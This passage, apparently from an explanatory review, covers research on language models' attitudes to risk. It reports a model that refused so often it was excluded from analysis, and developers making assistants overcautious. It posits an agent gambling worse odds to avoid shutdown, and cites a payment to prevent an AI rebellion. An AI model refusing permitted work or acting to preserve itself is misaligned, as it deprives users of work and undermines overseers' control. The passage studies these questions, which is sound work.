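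A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% of the time when the certain option came first. The researchers suspect that it was reacting to the wording, so its refusals may not be a sign of extreme caution.

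The paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than three other leading models, but its own table shows that Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. The table measures how much each model's answers vary, so higher numbers mean less stability. When the researchers repeated the same question, the standard deviation of Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. Showing the certain amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's answer by about 1.5 tokens and had no effect on the others. Opus 5's lower stability fits the researchers' suggestion that models give more stable answers when they apply a single rule, such as choosing the highest average.

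*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with one another and found more consistency. Five of the six models it tested kept the same order, from most to least cautious, across three tasks. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a model's rank can stay the same even if its caution changes a great deal.

### What coin flips cannot show

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only gambles with even odds. A rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(½) = ½ would look risk-neutral in all their tests, even if it gave a one-in-a-million disaster a thousand times its proper weight. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how a model treats the unlikely disasters that matter most for safety.

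The benchmark also doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values what is at stake. Opus 5's choice to make fewer decisions on its own looks like risk aversion if more independence is always better. But a risk-neutral agent could make the same choice if it thought too much independence was harmful. The researchers add that answers about hypothetical gambles may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

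### When an agent can run out of resources

A model's circumstances can also change how it handles risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia et al., NeurIPS 2025) studies agents that have to stop once their resources run out, and shows that this threat can make an agent either more cautious or more reckless, even if its underlying goal stays the same.

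For example, suppose an AI agent must pay $100 for computing power at the end of the day or shut down. It can earn $40 for certain or take a 20% chance of $100. If it has $70, it takes the certain $40, which is enough to keep it running. If it has $50, the certain $40 would leave it $10 short, so the gamble is its only chance to continue, even though the gamble pays just $20 on average.

The agent's owner may not face the same threat. An owner who can add money or start another copy of the agent would rather have the $40 in both cases. A test of an agent with plenty of money could therefore miss how it behaves when it is about to run out. Developers could reduce the problem by giving agents reserves, or by letting them pause and ask for more money instead of shutting down.

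### Whose caution should an AI copy?

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. If it acts as a user's proxy, as a financial adviser might, it should follow the user's attitude to risk. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, the developer can set a sensible level of caution, and users can choose between products.

The case for copying the user's attitude to risk is strongest when only the user stands to lose. Even then, the AI shouldn't simply imitate the user's past choices. Someone who turns down small favourable bets may be making a mistake, and Rabin's theorem shows that an expected utility agent that extended those refusals to larger stakes could turn down extremely favourable bets. The AI could instead show the user the likely results of many such decisions and ask which policy they prefer.

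A reckless user has no right to impose serious risks on other people, so developers and society have a reason to set limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that nobody may be clearly responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. A developer can see risks that individual users can't, such as a flaw that makes every copy fail at once. But to protect themselves from blame, developers may make an assistant too cautious.

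Current models differ in how they treat other people's risks. When the basic token game had no further consequences, five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested changed their choices depending on who would benefit, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Kimi K3 valued the coin flip at 9.60 tokens for itself but 7.76 for a person. This may suit a cautious user, but a user who wants the highest average return would do better with one of the other four models.

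Developers who follow Forethought's proposal want the AI to be cautious with its own money without imposing that caution on users. The statements in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* include this distinction, and Gemma-4-31B partly learned it. After its best character training, the model made the CARA agent's choice in 81% of questions about its own computing time, up from 23%, but in only 26% of questions about a user's money, up from 21%. Tie training made it much more cautious with the user's money as well, raising that figure to 81%. The smaller Gemma model also became more cautious with users' money after character training.

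The same constitutions let a developer or operator (a business that builds a product on the model) choose a different α for the AI's own resources. This is useful in experiments, but it could remove the protection the training is meant to provide. If an operator set α to one in a billion, the payment needed to prevent a rebellion in Forethought's main example would rise from $393 to $3.93 billion. A developer that relied on the AI's caution for safety would have to stop operators from changing this setting.
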